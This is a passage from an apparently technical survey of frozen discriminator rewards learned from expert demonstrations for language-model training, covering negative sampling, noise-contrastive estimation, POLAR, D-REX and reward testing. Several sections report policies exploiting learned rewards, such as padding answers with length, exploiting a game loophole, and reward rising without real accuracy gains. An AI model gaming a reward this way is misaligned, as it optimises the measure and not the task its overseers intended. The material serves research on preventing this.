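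Sun and van der Schaar cite selected responses that scored above the demonstrations as evidence of extrapolation. They contrast this with SPIN, which repeatedly trains a model to prefer the demonstrations to its own latest answers, and which they think can't surpass the demonstrator. The Harmless results are not a good test of this, because GPT-4's demonstrations had a golden score of only 1.70 and the fine-tuned model had already reached 1.79 before any selection. SPIN also scored above the demonstrations in all three rounds, with scores between 1.75 and 1.77.

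Another problem with the argument for Init-SFT is that the pairing removes only the cues that fine-tuning fails to copy, and fine-tuning is good at copying style. If GPT-4 uses headings, the fine-tuned model will probably use them too, while the initial model won't, so an Init-SFT discriminator can learn to reward headings just as an Init-Demo one can.

### Restricting the input

The other remedy keeps the demonstrations as positive examples but hides most of the text from the discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues call their version PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). Its discriminator receives only eight numbers for each response: two scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five for topics, and one for length. Another language model, Gemma 3 27B, rates helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and each rating is divided by 10. A standard statistical method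 finds the topics by grouping words that tend to occur together. Length is the token count divided by 2,048.

Each audience's logistic regression has an intercept and 44 weights, one for each of these numbers, their squares and their 28 pairwise products. A penalty keeps the weights small. The squares let a feature's effect level off or reverse, and the products let it depend on another feature, so extra length can count for more in a harmless response than in a harmful one.

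This discriminator can't see a heading or a catchphrase directly, and people can read its weights. The reading takes some care, though. In the discriminators that Wiliński and colleagues fitted for an already fine-tuned policy, the weight on length was 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children, which suggests that length matters more in answers to children. But length also appears in a square and in several products:

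| Term | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.57 | 3.75 |
| Length squared | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness × length | −1.78 | −4.52 |
| Harmlessness × length | 2.68 | 4.32 |

For a response of 532 tokens (the average for the demonstrations) with helpfulness 8 and harmlessness 9, another 100 tokens would add 0.25 to the adult logit and 0.22 to the child logit, ignoring the products with topics. The two discriminators therefore reward extra length about equally, and a policy could exploit either one by writing longer responses. A policy trained on the frozen version did learn to write much longer responses.

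Hiding the text also doesn't ensure that the remaining signal measures quality. In PARED, much of the information about quality comes from Gemma's two ratings, and the demonstrations only determine how to weight them. Wiliński and colleagues also fitted a discriminator on length and topics alone, without the ratings. On held-out responses, its score correlated with length at 0.94 for adults and 0.92 for children, so it measured little besides length. The topic shares could also reveal whether a response came from an expert or the model, because they are computed from word frequencies, which a writer's favourite words affect.

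One of their controls gives some idea of how much authorship matters. They measured AUC, the chance that a random demonstration outscores a random negative sample (0.5 means the score doesn't separate them). AUC was 0.875 when GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote the negatives. It fell to 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, using the audience instructions for the demonstrations and a neutral prompt for the negatives. Some of this drop presumably reflects the loss of authorship cues, but GPT-5.1 also writes better answers than the smaller model under any prompt, so the control can't separate the effect of authorship from that of quality.

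PARED's features are also relevant to the argument against SFT-Demo. They separated the small model's responses from the demonstrations with an AUC of 0.83 before fine-tuning and 0.52, barely above chance, afterwards. A discriminator fitted after fine-tuning therefore has only small differences to learn from, and some of them may be sampling noise.

The main drawback of restricting the input is that somebody has to choose the features in advance, and PARED can't reward anything those features miss. A less severe restriction is to give the discriminator a summary of each response. According to Wiliński and colleagues, *Right in the Right Way* found that discriminators given whole stories exploited length and destabilised training, while summarised features made learning more stable. A summary can preserve qualities that nobody thought to list, but its wording could also reveal whether the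 response came from the expert or the model.

### The quality of the demonstrations

The experiments above used a single strong expert, and Sun and van der Schaar acknowledge that they did not fully explore how the quality, diversity and coverage of demonstrations affect the result. The log-density ratio is the best available guide when experts make mistakes or disagree.

The ratio implies that an expert's mistake does harm only if it is more common in the demonstrations than in the negative samples. Suppose 10% of the demonstrations contain an error. If 30% of the negative samples also contain it, the error contributes $\log(0.1/0.3) = -1.1$ to the score, and training correctly discourages it. If only 2% do, it contributes $+1.6$, and a frozen reward keeps rewarding it even after the policy's error rate passes the expert's 10%. The errors to look for are therefore those peculiar to the expert,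 such as an overworked physician's habit of leaving out the dose, if the policy nearly always states it.

Experts who disagree cause a similar problem. If half the experts write short answers and half write long ones, while the policy writes long ones 90% of the time, a short answer scores $\log(0.5/0.1) = 1.6$ and a long one $\log(0.5/0.9) = -0.6$. With a weak KL penalty, the policy will end up writing almost only short answers, although the experts were evenly split.

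If the disagreement follows a known variable, developers can fit a separate discriminator for each group, as Wiliński and colleagues did for their two audiences. For safety training, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a separate reward model for each category of harm, with a balanced set of demonstrations covering seven categories. A high AUC does not show that one discriminator is enough. When Wiliński and colleagues pooled the audiences without telling the classifier which was which, AUC hardly changed (0.873 against 0.875). Much of what separates GPT-5.1 from the smaller model must be common to both audiences, so a classifier can reach a high AUC from these shared differences and still have the wrong weights for children.

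Demonstrations can also be missing where they matter most. Sun and van der Schaar started with 42,500 harmlessness prompts, but GPT-4's content filter left them with demonstrations for only 25,600. The filter presumably blocked many of the most dangerous requests, for which an example of a good refusal would have been most useful.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the discriminator. A large network reading raw text can separate 500 demonstrations from 500 other responses in many ways, and many of these will rely on accidental differences. PARED has only 44 weights to fit for each audience. In the training runs of Wiliński and colleagues, going from 500 demonstrations to 4,000 raised the win rate of the reward alone by 7.5 points, compared with 21.1 points for SFT. A plausible explanation is that a small discriminator soon learns all it can from eight numbers, so more demonstrations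 add little. Init-SFT can also make a small collection more useful, because the fine-tuned model can write any number of positives, including for prompts that the expert never answered, but all of them inherit that model's errors.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to human experts. Despite their paper's title, Wiliński and colleagues used no human demonstrations. Their expert was GPT-5.1, instructed by a system prompt to give adults helpful answers with standard safety precautions and to behave in a stricter, age-appropriate way with children. The discriminator therefore learned what GPT-5.1 does under those instructions, which may differ from what a good teacher would do.

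Human demonstrations would probably have different telltale features from model-written ones. A single model has consistent habits that are easy to detect, while a group of people varies more, so any one habit is less informative. But people make typing errors and leave answers half-finished, which language models rarely do, so a discriminator that reads raw text could reward misspellings.

### Tells to remove or match before fitting

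Developers can simply delete a tell that has nothing to do with quality, such as a speaker label. Length is harder, because the right length is part of a good answer. For a feature like this, they can select or weight the negative samples so that both sets have a similar distribution, which hides the difference from the discriminator, including whatever part of it was real. The following are worth checking:

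- Use the same prompts, equally often, in both sets. If a filter blocked the expert's answer to a prompt, drop the policy's answers to it too. Otherwise the discriminator can learn to recognise the subjects that the filter blocks.
- Remove speaker labels, leftover instructions and end-of-text markers. Sun and van der Schaar collected demonstrations by asking GPT-4 to complete a chat log, a format that makes stray speaker labels likely.
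- Apply the same token limit to both sets, and treat unfinished answers the same way. Wiliński and colleagues capped the policy's responses at 2,048 tokens but didn't clip longer demonstrations, so a response above the limit could only be the expert's.
- Count length with one tokeniser for both sets, then match it or leave it out. The frozen PARED reward did much better without the length feature.
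- Convert headings, bold text, lists, emoji and quotation marks to a common plain style, unless the layout is part of what the policy should learn.
- Delete stock openings, closing offers of further help, and any mention of the model's name or maker.
- Sample both sets at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. In a second experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations at temperature 0, while the policy sampled at 0.7 during training.
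- Correct spelling and typing errors in human demonstrations.

Developers can check whether surface features still distinguish expert responses from model samples by training a simple classifier on those features alone, such as punctuation counts, line breaks and length. If the classifier separates the two sets well on held-out responses, the discriminator can use the same features.

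## Choosing the negative samples

Even with the surface tells gone, a discriminator can learn a poor reward if developers choose the wrong negative samples. If the samples are far worse than the demonstrations, the discriminator can separate the two by crude signs, and its score distinguishes only terrible answers from passable ones. If they are nearly as good as the demonstrations, the score captures finer differences, but the discriminator has no examples of the bad answers that the policy may produce later in training.

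If the negative samples mostly ignore the child's question, an answer only has to stay on topic to score well. If they come from a well fine-tuned model instead, they stay on topic like the expert answers, and the discriminator has to separate the two by the quality of the explanation. But its training data would include no off-topic answers, so it might score one highly. Developers who keep refitting the discriminator can add such answers when the policy starts producing them. If the reward is frozen, the negative samples have to cover in advance the kinds of bad answers the policy might produce at any point in training.

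### Noise-contrastive estimation

In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) study a closely related statistical problem. They fit a probability model $p_\theta$ by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. They choose the noise distribution $q$, so they know its density. The classifier's logit is $\log p_\theta(y) - \log q(y)$, in which only $p_\theta$ is unknown, so improving the classifier improves the model.

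Gutmann and Hyvärinen warn that noise very unlike the data may make the classification so easy that the model learns little about the data's structure. They also show that the method can't learn the density in regions where the noise has no samples. They advise choosing noise that has a known density, is easy to sample and resembles the data in some respect, then drawing as much of it as the computer can handle. With a large data set, an already normalised model and noise that has the same distribution as the data, one noise sample per data point gives an estimate with twice the variance of maximum likelihood, and ten give 1.1 times.

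Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) show in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* that the best noise generally has a different distribution from the data. They fixed the total number of samples and calculated the best noise for Gaussian data with one unknown parameter. When the unknown was the variance, the best Gaussian noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data. With no restriction on the shape of its distribution, the best noise was concentrated where data are common and where their density changes most with the parameter. The best proportion of noise samples was generally below 50%.

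These problems have only one or two dimensions, and calculating the ideal noise requires the distribution that the method is meant to estimate, so the numbers don't carry over to text. The advice on how many negative samples to draw depends on whether computation or data is scarce. Chehab and colleagues assume that computation is limited and data are plentiful, which is roughly true of demonstrations from GPT-5.1. A developer with 500 answers from physicians has few demonstrations but can easily generate negative samples, so drawing several for each demonstration makes sense.

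A frozen reward also differs from noise-contrastive estimation in that it keeps the logit rather than $p_\theta$. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's method can learn $p_\theta$ even when the noise matches the data perfectly. But if $q$ matched the expert perfectly, the ideal logit would be zero for every response, leaving no reward to learn. Moving the negative samples closer to the expert therefore helps only up to a point.

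### When the expert is too far away

The opposite error is harder to notice because the classifier, like the one for the two distant bell curves, can separate the samples very well and still estimate the density ratio badly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared when the KL divergence between the distributions exceeded about 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

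Divergence adds up over tokens, so long texts can easily reach 20 nats. Wiliński and colleagues' demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. If a small model gave each of the expert's tokens about 4% less probability than the expert did, the total for an answer of that length would be about 20 nats. The 20-nat threshold is a rule of thumb from other kinds of data, but it suggests that there will often be a chasm when a discriminator reads whole answers. Hiding most of the text also helps with this, because the divergence between two sets of summary features can't exceed the divergence between the full texts.

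Adding data is an inefficient way to reduce the error. Rhodes and colleagues tested a classifier with a single parameter, so neither a bad model nor failed optimisation could explain the error. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far off, and the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) identify another cause in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, where they prove that badly chosen noise can make the loss so flat that gradient descent makes little progress. A discriminator with near-perfect accuracy may therefore have too little information and too little gradient to learn from.

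Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to build a chain of intermediate distributions, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses one classifier with many classes instead of a chain of two-way classifiers. In language-model training, the fine-tuned model is a natural intermediate step between the initial model $\pi_0$ and the expert:

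$$\log\frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Only the first term on the right needs a discriminator, because the second is the score that Sun and van der Schaar calculated directly. This is an inference from the identity, and its weakness is that the discriminator would have to score answers from the initial model without having trained on any. Rhodes and colleagues used classifiers that worked despite a similar mismatch, but they consider the question open.

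### The initial model or the fine-tuned one

The initial model is the easiest source of negative samples and the one most like an untrained policy, but its samples are far from the expert data. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* tested this with a discriminator that kept learning. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct skipped the initial round of fine-tuning, its final score on the main test set fell from 50.8 to 49.7. The researchers attribute the drop to how easily the discriminator could tell the untuned model's answers from the teacher's.

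Fine-tuned models write harder negative samples but cover only a narrow range of answers. In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned a model, trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the policy wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. The fine-tuned model had presumably written few such answers, so the discriminator had little training in scoring them low.

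Varying the sampling temperature is an easy way to widen the range of negative samples. But Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that a low temperature gave too little contrast to learn from, while a high temperature distorted each model's character. They settled on 1.0 and excluded the least likely tokens. High-temperature samples also tend to contain scrambled words, which have little in common with the fluent padding or flattery that a policy writes when it exploits a reward.

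Intermediate checkpoints from fine-tuning avoid that problem, since each one is a coherent model with its own mistakes. They require only storage and sampling time. However, they all come from supervised training, and reinforcement learning may produce a policy unlike any of them.

### Mixing several sources

Developers can ease this dilemma by mixing negative samples from different sources. Suppose the expert and the fine-tuned model each pad an answer with repetition once in 10,000 times. The ideal score of a padded answer is 0, but a real discriminator may never be trained on one, so it could give it any score. Now suppose a fifth of the negative samples come from a second source that pads half its answers. The mixture pads about 10% of the time, so the ideal score of a padded answer falls to $\log(0.0001/0.1)$, or −6.9. Answers that the fine-tuned model writes but the second source doesn't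 become a fifth rarer in the negative samples, which raises their ideal scores by 0.22 without changing how they rank against each other.

The discriminator may also penalise the good features of the added source. If a weak model's answers are padded but reliably advise children to ask an adult for help, adding them makes that advice more common among the negative samples, so the discriminator scores it lower. Developers should therefore prefer sources with faults the policy might plausibly develop and strengths the fine-tuned model already has.

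*Real or Fake?* (Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a classifier trained to tell human text from language models' continuations could also recognise text from a generator it had never seen. On Wikipedia articles, a classifier trained against a small transformer scored 87.9% on that transformer's text and 86.5% on text from a convolutional network, an older design. A classifier trained against the convolutional network scored 92.9% on that network's text but only 81.2% on the transformer's. The transformer's text was harder to detect, and using it as the negative samples produced the classifier that transferred better.

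The classifiers were more sensitive to a change of subject matter. Accuracy on Wikipedia was 76.4% for a classifier trained on Wikipedia, 65.5% for one trained on news and 59.1% for one trained on fiction. Training on two of the three collections improved accuracy on the third a lot. This test is harsher than policy training with a frozen reward, where the expert stays the same, because here the human text changed as well as the generator. The results still suggest that variety among the prompts may matter as much as variety among the models.

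A follow-up, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020), asked whether classifiers can reliably detect generated text. It concluded that they can when the generator's training data is available, and its answer was "guardedly affirmative" when the data isn't. The generators of 2019 and 2020 were far weaker than current ones, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest.

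### A reward trained on 184 policies

POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning) is the most ambitious test of variety. Dou and colleagues collected text from 184 policies: 53 chat models and 131 base models, which only continue text. The base models included 78 training checkpoints of a single model. For each prompt, one policy wrote two texts and a different policy wrote a third. The reward model was trained with a Bradley-Terry loss to give a higher score to the pair from the same policy, so it learned to judge whether two texts come from the same policy, whichever policy that is.

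Human annotators then ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts, and Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on those rankings. The reward model stayed fixed during policy training and compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer to the same prompt from a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. Policy training made one pass through 1.25 million prompts in batches of 1,024, or about 1,200 batches.

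The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR raised InternLM3-8B-Instruct's average over 20 benchmarks from 56.5 to 63.2. Supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers left it at 56.4, and the best conventional reward model in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, raised it to 60.5. When Dou and colleagues skipped the training on many policies and kept everything else, the average was 60.8. The variety of policies therefore accounted for about 2.4 points of the 6.7-point gain, and the human rankings, the reference answers and the other parts of the set-up accounted for the rest.

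These results are encouraging for fixed rewards, but they provide limited evidence about unseen policies. Dou and colleagues trained four models with the reward, and three of them were among the 184 policies. The fourth, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, was not, and it gained about as much as the others, but the 78 checkpoints came from its base model.

POLAR also differs from a plain frozen discriminator. It needs fine-tuning on human rankings, which raised the smaller version's accuracy at predicting people's preferences from 66% to 74%. It also needs an expert answer for every prompt during policy training. Training the larger version on many policies took 175 hours on 912 high-end processors.

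One of Dou and colleagues' examples shows a remaining weakness. The question was how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". A candidate identical to the reference scored 0.7, and the wrong answers scored between −9.5 and −10.9. A candidate that counted the letters and reached the right answer scored −6.5, much closer to the wrong answers than to the reference. The ranking is sensible, but a policy would gain more by copying the reference's format than by getting the answer right in its own way.

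### Damaged demonstrations and ranked noise

Developers can also make negative samples by damaging the demonstrations, for example by changing a fact or deleting a safety warning. *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (2018) provides a theory for the general approach of creating noise by altering observed data. A damaged demonstration keeps the expert's vocabulary and layout, so the discriminator can't succeed by recognising the author. However, somebody has to think of the faults in advance, and the editing may leave traces. For example, the discriminator may learn to detect the abrupt transition left by a deleted warning.

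In robotics, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, took this further by producing damage in degrees. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrator by supervised learning.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At level $\epsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its usual action otherwise.
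3. Rank every run above all runs with more noise.
4. Train a reward network so that the total reward of a run is higher than that of any run ranked below it.
5. Freeze the network and train a new policy on it by reinforcement learning.

The ranking provides information that an ordinary comparison with an expert lacks. Brown and colleagues prove that a reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still give equal scores to two other policies when one is far worse than the other. Policy training depends on comparisons between such policies, because the policy passes through many stages that fall short of the expert. If the ranking separates these levels of quality, the reward increases as the policy improves.

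Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, using mediocre demonstrations from partly trained agents. They used 20 noise levels with five runs each for the robots, and five levels with 20 runs each for the games. The new policy beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, where it averaged −9.5 against the demonstrator's 3.7. In Q\*bert it scored 22,544 against a best demonstration of 850, by exploiting a known loophole in the game. The reported figures are the best of three training runs, so they overstate how well the method typically performs. Results also varied widely on one of the robots.

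D-REX is one of the clearer successes for a fixed reward, but it depends on performance getting steadily worse as noise increases. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex domains, and that the policy can still reach states that the demonstrations don't contain. Language seems to be such a domain, since a few random words ruin a sentence rather than making it a slightly worse answer. Ranking outputs from the expert, fine-tuned model, early checkpoint and initial model, in that order, is probably a better equivalent to adding noise. The success of Sun and van der Schaar's Init-SFT reward, which compares two of those levels, supports this. However, a fine-tuned model doesn't beat the initial one on every prompt, so some of the automatic rankings will be wrong.

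### Samples from earlier training

None of these sources shows what a policy does when it optimises a discriminator's score. Training a policy against a preliminary reward shows this directly, and the policy's outputs can then serve as negative samples for the final reward. If the policy learned to write 1,300-token answers, the final discriminator would be trained on those answers as negative samples. This requires an extra run of reinforcement learning, and the policy may find a different exploit the second time.

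Finn and colleagues did something similar in guided cost learning, where each update of the cost function used all the samples collected so far. The best recent evidence on old samples comes from Ma and colleagues, who studied discriminators that learn alongside a language model. If every negative sample comes from the current policy, a fault that the policy has temporarily stopped showing disappears from the discriminator's training data. For instance, if a policy switches from inventing facts to refusing questions, the discriminator learns to penalise refusals but gets few negative examples of invented facts.

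Ma and colleagues kept a pool of 4,096 past comparisons, each containing a prompt, the expert's answer and an answer from an earlier version of the policy. Half of each discriminator batch of 256 came from this pool and half from the current policy. The baseline took all its negative samples from the current policy. The old comparisons replaced new ones, so the discriminator did no extra training, and the policy learned only from its latest answers. GPT-5 Chat supplied the 192,014 expert answers, and the policies were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

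Three language models judged the results on four sets of prompts. Each judge rated the policy's answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10. The policy's score is its percentage share of the total, so 50 means the policy and the reference were rated equally. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| Policy | Judge | Before training | Current samples only | With the pool | Gain from the pool |
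|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 2.0 |

The average gains are small, at 1.0 to 2.0 points, but the pool helped in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and prompt set. These combinations aren't independent tests, because they share prompts and answers. Ma and colleagues ran three paired training runs for each policy.

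The discriminator also became steadier. Its accuracy is how often it scored the expert's answer above a fresh answer from the policy. Over a run of 748 updates, this accuracy fell below 50% once with the pool, compared with six times without it, and its lowest value rose from 41.4% to 46.1%. The policies in the two runs also differed, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the discriminator.

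To check whether the pool had changed the reward, Ma and colleagues used both final discriminators to score the same answers, eight for each of 128 prompts. The two discriminators' rankings of each prompt's eight answers had an average correlation of 0.80. The two rewards largely agreed but differed enough to give a policy different training signals.

Ma and colleagues explain the benefit as a trade-off between bias and variance. Old samples bias the discriminator, because the ideal score for the current policy depends only on current samples, but they can also make the learned score vary less from batch to batch. The pool reduces the total error if it lowers the variance by more than the square of the bias.

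The discriminator kept learning throughout, so any conclusion about a frozen reward is an inference. The results make it plausible that a discriminator is better when its negative samples come from several versions of the policy. But the pool held samples only from past policies, covering about the last 16 steps of training. A frozen reward must score samples from policies that don't exist yet when it is trained, and a preliminary training run can only approximate those policies.

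### Correcting for a known proposal

Guided cost learning removes the reward's dependence on $q$ with importance weights. Finn and colleagues start from the maximum-entropy model, $p_E(y) = e^{r(y)}/Z$, and estimate $Z$ from $M$ samples of $q$:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{r(y_j)}}{q(y_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q(y_j)$ gives more weight to samples that $q$ rarely produces, to compensate for their rarity. Without the division, the average estimates $\sum_y q(y)e^{r(y)}$, and the best fit is $r = \log(p_E/q)$ plus a constant, the same ratio that a discriminator learns. With the division, the best fit is $\log p_E$ plus a constant, whatever the proposal $q$. In the earlier two-type example, where the expert produces A four times as often as B and $q$ produces B four times as often as A, the weights reduce the gap between the scores from $\log 16$ to $\log 4$. Finn and colleagues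 show that without the weights, the likelihood estimate is inconsistent and the method fails to recover good cost functions.

When the samples come from $k$ different sources, the weight becomes one over the average density, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\kappa} q_\kappa(y_j)$. Each sample needs a probability under every source, including those that didn't produce it. Finn and colleagues also had to add demonstrations to the samples, because with small batches the objective could otherwise grow without bound. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) therefore defines the density in the weights as an equal mixture of the demonstration and policy densities.

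Whether this correction helps depends on the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$. If the reference policy is also the proposal, the uncorrected ratio gives $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot p_E/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is exactly the expert. The corrected reward gives $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot p_E$, which in the example would make the policy choose A and B equally often. The correction suits training that rewards randomness and has no reference policy. With a KL penalty, it is simpler to draw most negative samples from the reference policy and use the uncorrected ratio.

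Importance weights are also impractical for long texts. The log-probabilities of two 500-token answers can easily differ by 20, which makes one weight almost 500 million times the other, so a single sample dominates the estimate. And developers can't calculate the weights for samples from a commercial model that returns only text.

### Building a negative set for a frozen reward

No experiment has settled the best proportions for a reward that will stay fixed. The proportions below are a reasonable starting point, based on the evidence above.

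1. Draw about half of the negative samples from the model that will start reinforcement learning, which should also be the reference policy. Use the same temperature and token limit as in the planned training.
2. If demonstrations are scarce, draw several negative samples for each one, up to about ten. Keep the number equal across prompts.
3. Train a trial discriminator and check it on held-out answers. If it is almost always right, restrict its input or use a better fine-tuned model as the starting point. If it is close to chance, there may be too little left for it to teach.
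4. Take about a fifth of the set from the initial model and intermediate checkpoints. Read some of these samples and discard sources that mostly produce gibberish.
5. Make about a tenth by damaging demonstrations, with one realistic fault in each. Apply harmless edits to a similar number of positive examples, so that signs of editing don't give the label away.
6. Train a policy against the trial discriminator and continue until its answers clearly deteriorate. Fill the last fifth with samples from the whole of that run, because the early stages contain subtler faults than the end.
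7. Leave out one source at a time, retrain on the others, and check whether the discriminator still scores demonstrations above the missing source. A failure shows where the set depends on having seen a particular fault.
8. Train the final discriminator from scratch on the complete set, freeze it, and store the exact mixture with its weights.

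## Testing the reward before training on it

The usual test of a classifier is whether it separates the two classes on held-out data, which here means demonstrations and negative samples for new prompts. A high AUC shows that the discriminator can tell expert responses from the model's, but GRPO needs it to rank responses from the same policy, which this test doesn't measure. For example, a discriminator that relies on bold headings could reach an AUC of 1 and still rank responses without headings no better than chance.

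### High AUC, modest ranking

Wiliński and colleagues measured both abilities. They trained a discriminator for each audience on 1,600 demonstrations and on responses from GPT-OSS-20B, then calculated its AUC on held-out prompts. GPT-OSS-20B then wrote 16 candidate answers to each of 400 new prompts per audience, and they compared the highest-scoring candidate with another picked at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

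| Audience | Held-out AUC | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.833 | 185 | 157 | 58 | 54.1% (48.8 to 59.3) |
| Child | 0.910 | 198 | 118 | 84 | 62.7% (57.2 to 67.8) |
| Both | | 383 | 275 | 142 | 58.2% (54.4 to 61.9) |

A score unrelated to quality would win 50% of the time, and the interval for adults includes 50%. So for adults, the experiment doesn't establish that the reward helps to choose between answers, despite an AUC of 0.833.

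Wiliński and colleagues found little variety in the candidate sets and suggest that the candidates were too similar for even a good reward to help much. This is probably part of the explanation, but the judge reached the same verdict in both orders for 658 of the 800 pairs, so most pairs differed in some way that it could detect consistently. Developers could check whether the problem is the candidates or the reward by having a second trusted judge pick the best of the 16. If its choice also wins only about 60% of the time, the candidates are too alike, but if it wins 90%, the reward is failing to identify the better candidates.

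A reward that ranks pairs only slightly better than chance can be enough to train a policy, because policy-gradient training averages over many thousands of comparisons and random errors largely cancel. Systematic errors remain after averaging, so a reward that is right 58% of the time with scattered mistakes may be more useful than one that is right 70% of the time but always overrates long answers. A test is therefore more useful if it shows which pairs the reward gets wrong as well as how many.

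### Correct answers and expert style

Mathematics allows a sharper test, because a program can check the final answer. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, trained a discriminator on worked solutions to school maths problems and used its logit at each token as a reward. A revised version of the paper, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls the method R-AIRL. The discriminator kept learning alongside the policy, so the results are more useful as an example of how to test a reward than as evidence of how a frozen one will perform.

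The researchers first tested whether the reward was higher for correct solutions or just for neatly formatted ones. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, the reward had a correlation of 0.27 with correctness and lower correlations with several measures of formatting. They conclude that the reward reflects validity more than style. They may be right, but a correlation of 0.27 means that correctness accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reward.

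The revised version made the test harder by changing the discriminator's training examples. Under a rule called answer agreement, the policy's solutions count as positive examples if their final answer matches the expert's and as negative otherwise. The researchers also damaged expert solutions by altering numbers, swapping the final answer with an earlier intermediate result, or flipping arithmetic signs. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B. The second column gives the probability that a correct solution outscores a wrong one, which is an AUC for correctness instead of authorship.

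| Discriminator's training examples | Correct outscores wrong | Gain from reranking 16 samples | Accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer agreement | 62% | 4 points | 31% |
| Answer agreement | 77% | 8 points | 56% |
| Plus altered numbers | 78% | 10 points | 58% |
| Plus swapped numbers | 84% | 15 points | 56% |
| Plus flipped signs | 85% | 18 points | 56% |

The top row is closest to the plain procedure, and its reward was the worst in every column, though it still ranked better than chance. Answer agreement accounts for most of the improvement, but it requires matching final answers, which is impossible for a question such as whether advice suits a child. Damaged demonstrations are possible in almost any domain. Here they made the reward much better at choosing between finished solutions and lowered its correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but they barely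 changed the trained policy's accuracy.

Reranking gains also depend on the model. In the first version of the paper, choosing among 16 samples by reward clearly beat choosing at random for the Llama models but gave no statistically significant gain for Qwen2.5. Fanconi and colleagues note that the rewards for Qwen's correct and wrong solutions overlapped more, and that the Qwen models were already so accurate that they had little room to improve.

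A reward for every token might also help locate mistakes. In Fanconi and colleagues' examples, the reward turns sharply negative at the first wrong step and is positive over the decisive calculations of correct solutions. This is encouraging, but the pattern looks stronger than it is because the plotted values are discounted sums, which carry a penalty into later tokens. A stricter test would insert one known error into each of several hundred correct solutions and count how often the lowest raw reward falls on the inserted error.

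The revised version uses the term reward–task decoupling for training runs in which the learned reward rises without a lasting gain in correct answers. Its results for Qwen2.5-7B on the school maths problems suggest that a ranking test wouldn't reliably predict such a failure:

| Reward given | Correct outscores wrong | Accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Once per solution | 69.9% | 85.8% |
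| At intervals | 70.1% | 78.8% |
| At every token | 71.4% | 38.4% |

All three rewards ranked solutions about equally well, but one produced a policy less than half as accurate as another. SFT alone reached 70.1% accuracy. The discriminators were trained jointly with their policies, so some of this difference in accuracy may come from unstable training that a frozen reward would avoid. Even so, the comparison suggests that ranking tests, which measure fidelity, are a poor guide to optimisability.

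### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose that the learned score is very accurate on the starting policy's responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this accuracy alone can't guarantee a good result after optimisation. Let $r^*$ be the true quality and $\hat r$ the learned reward. For a given prompt, the average error under the reference policy is

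$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\right].$$

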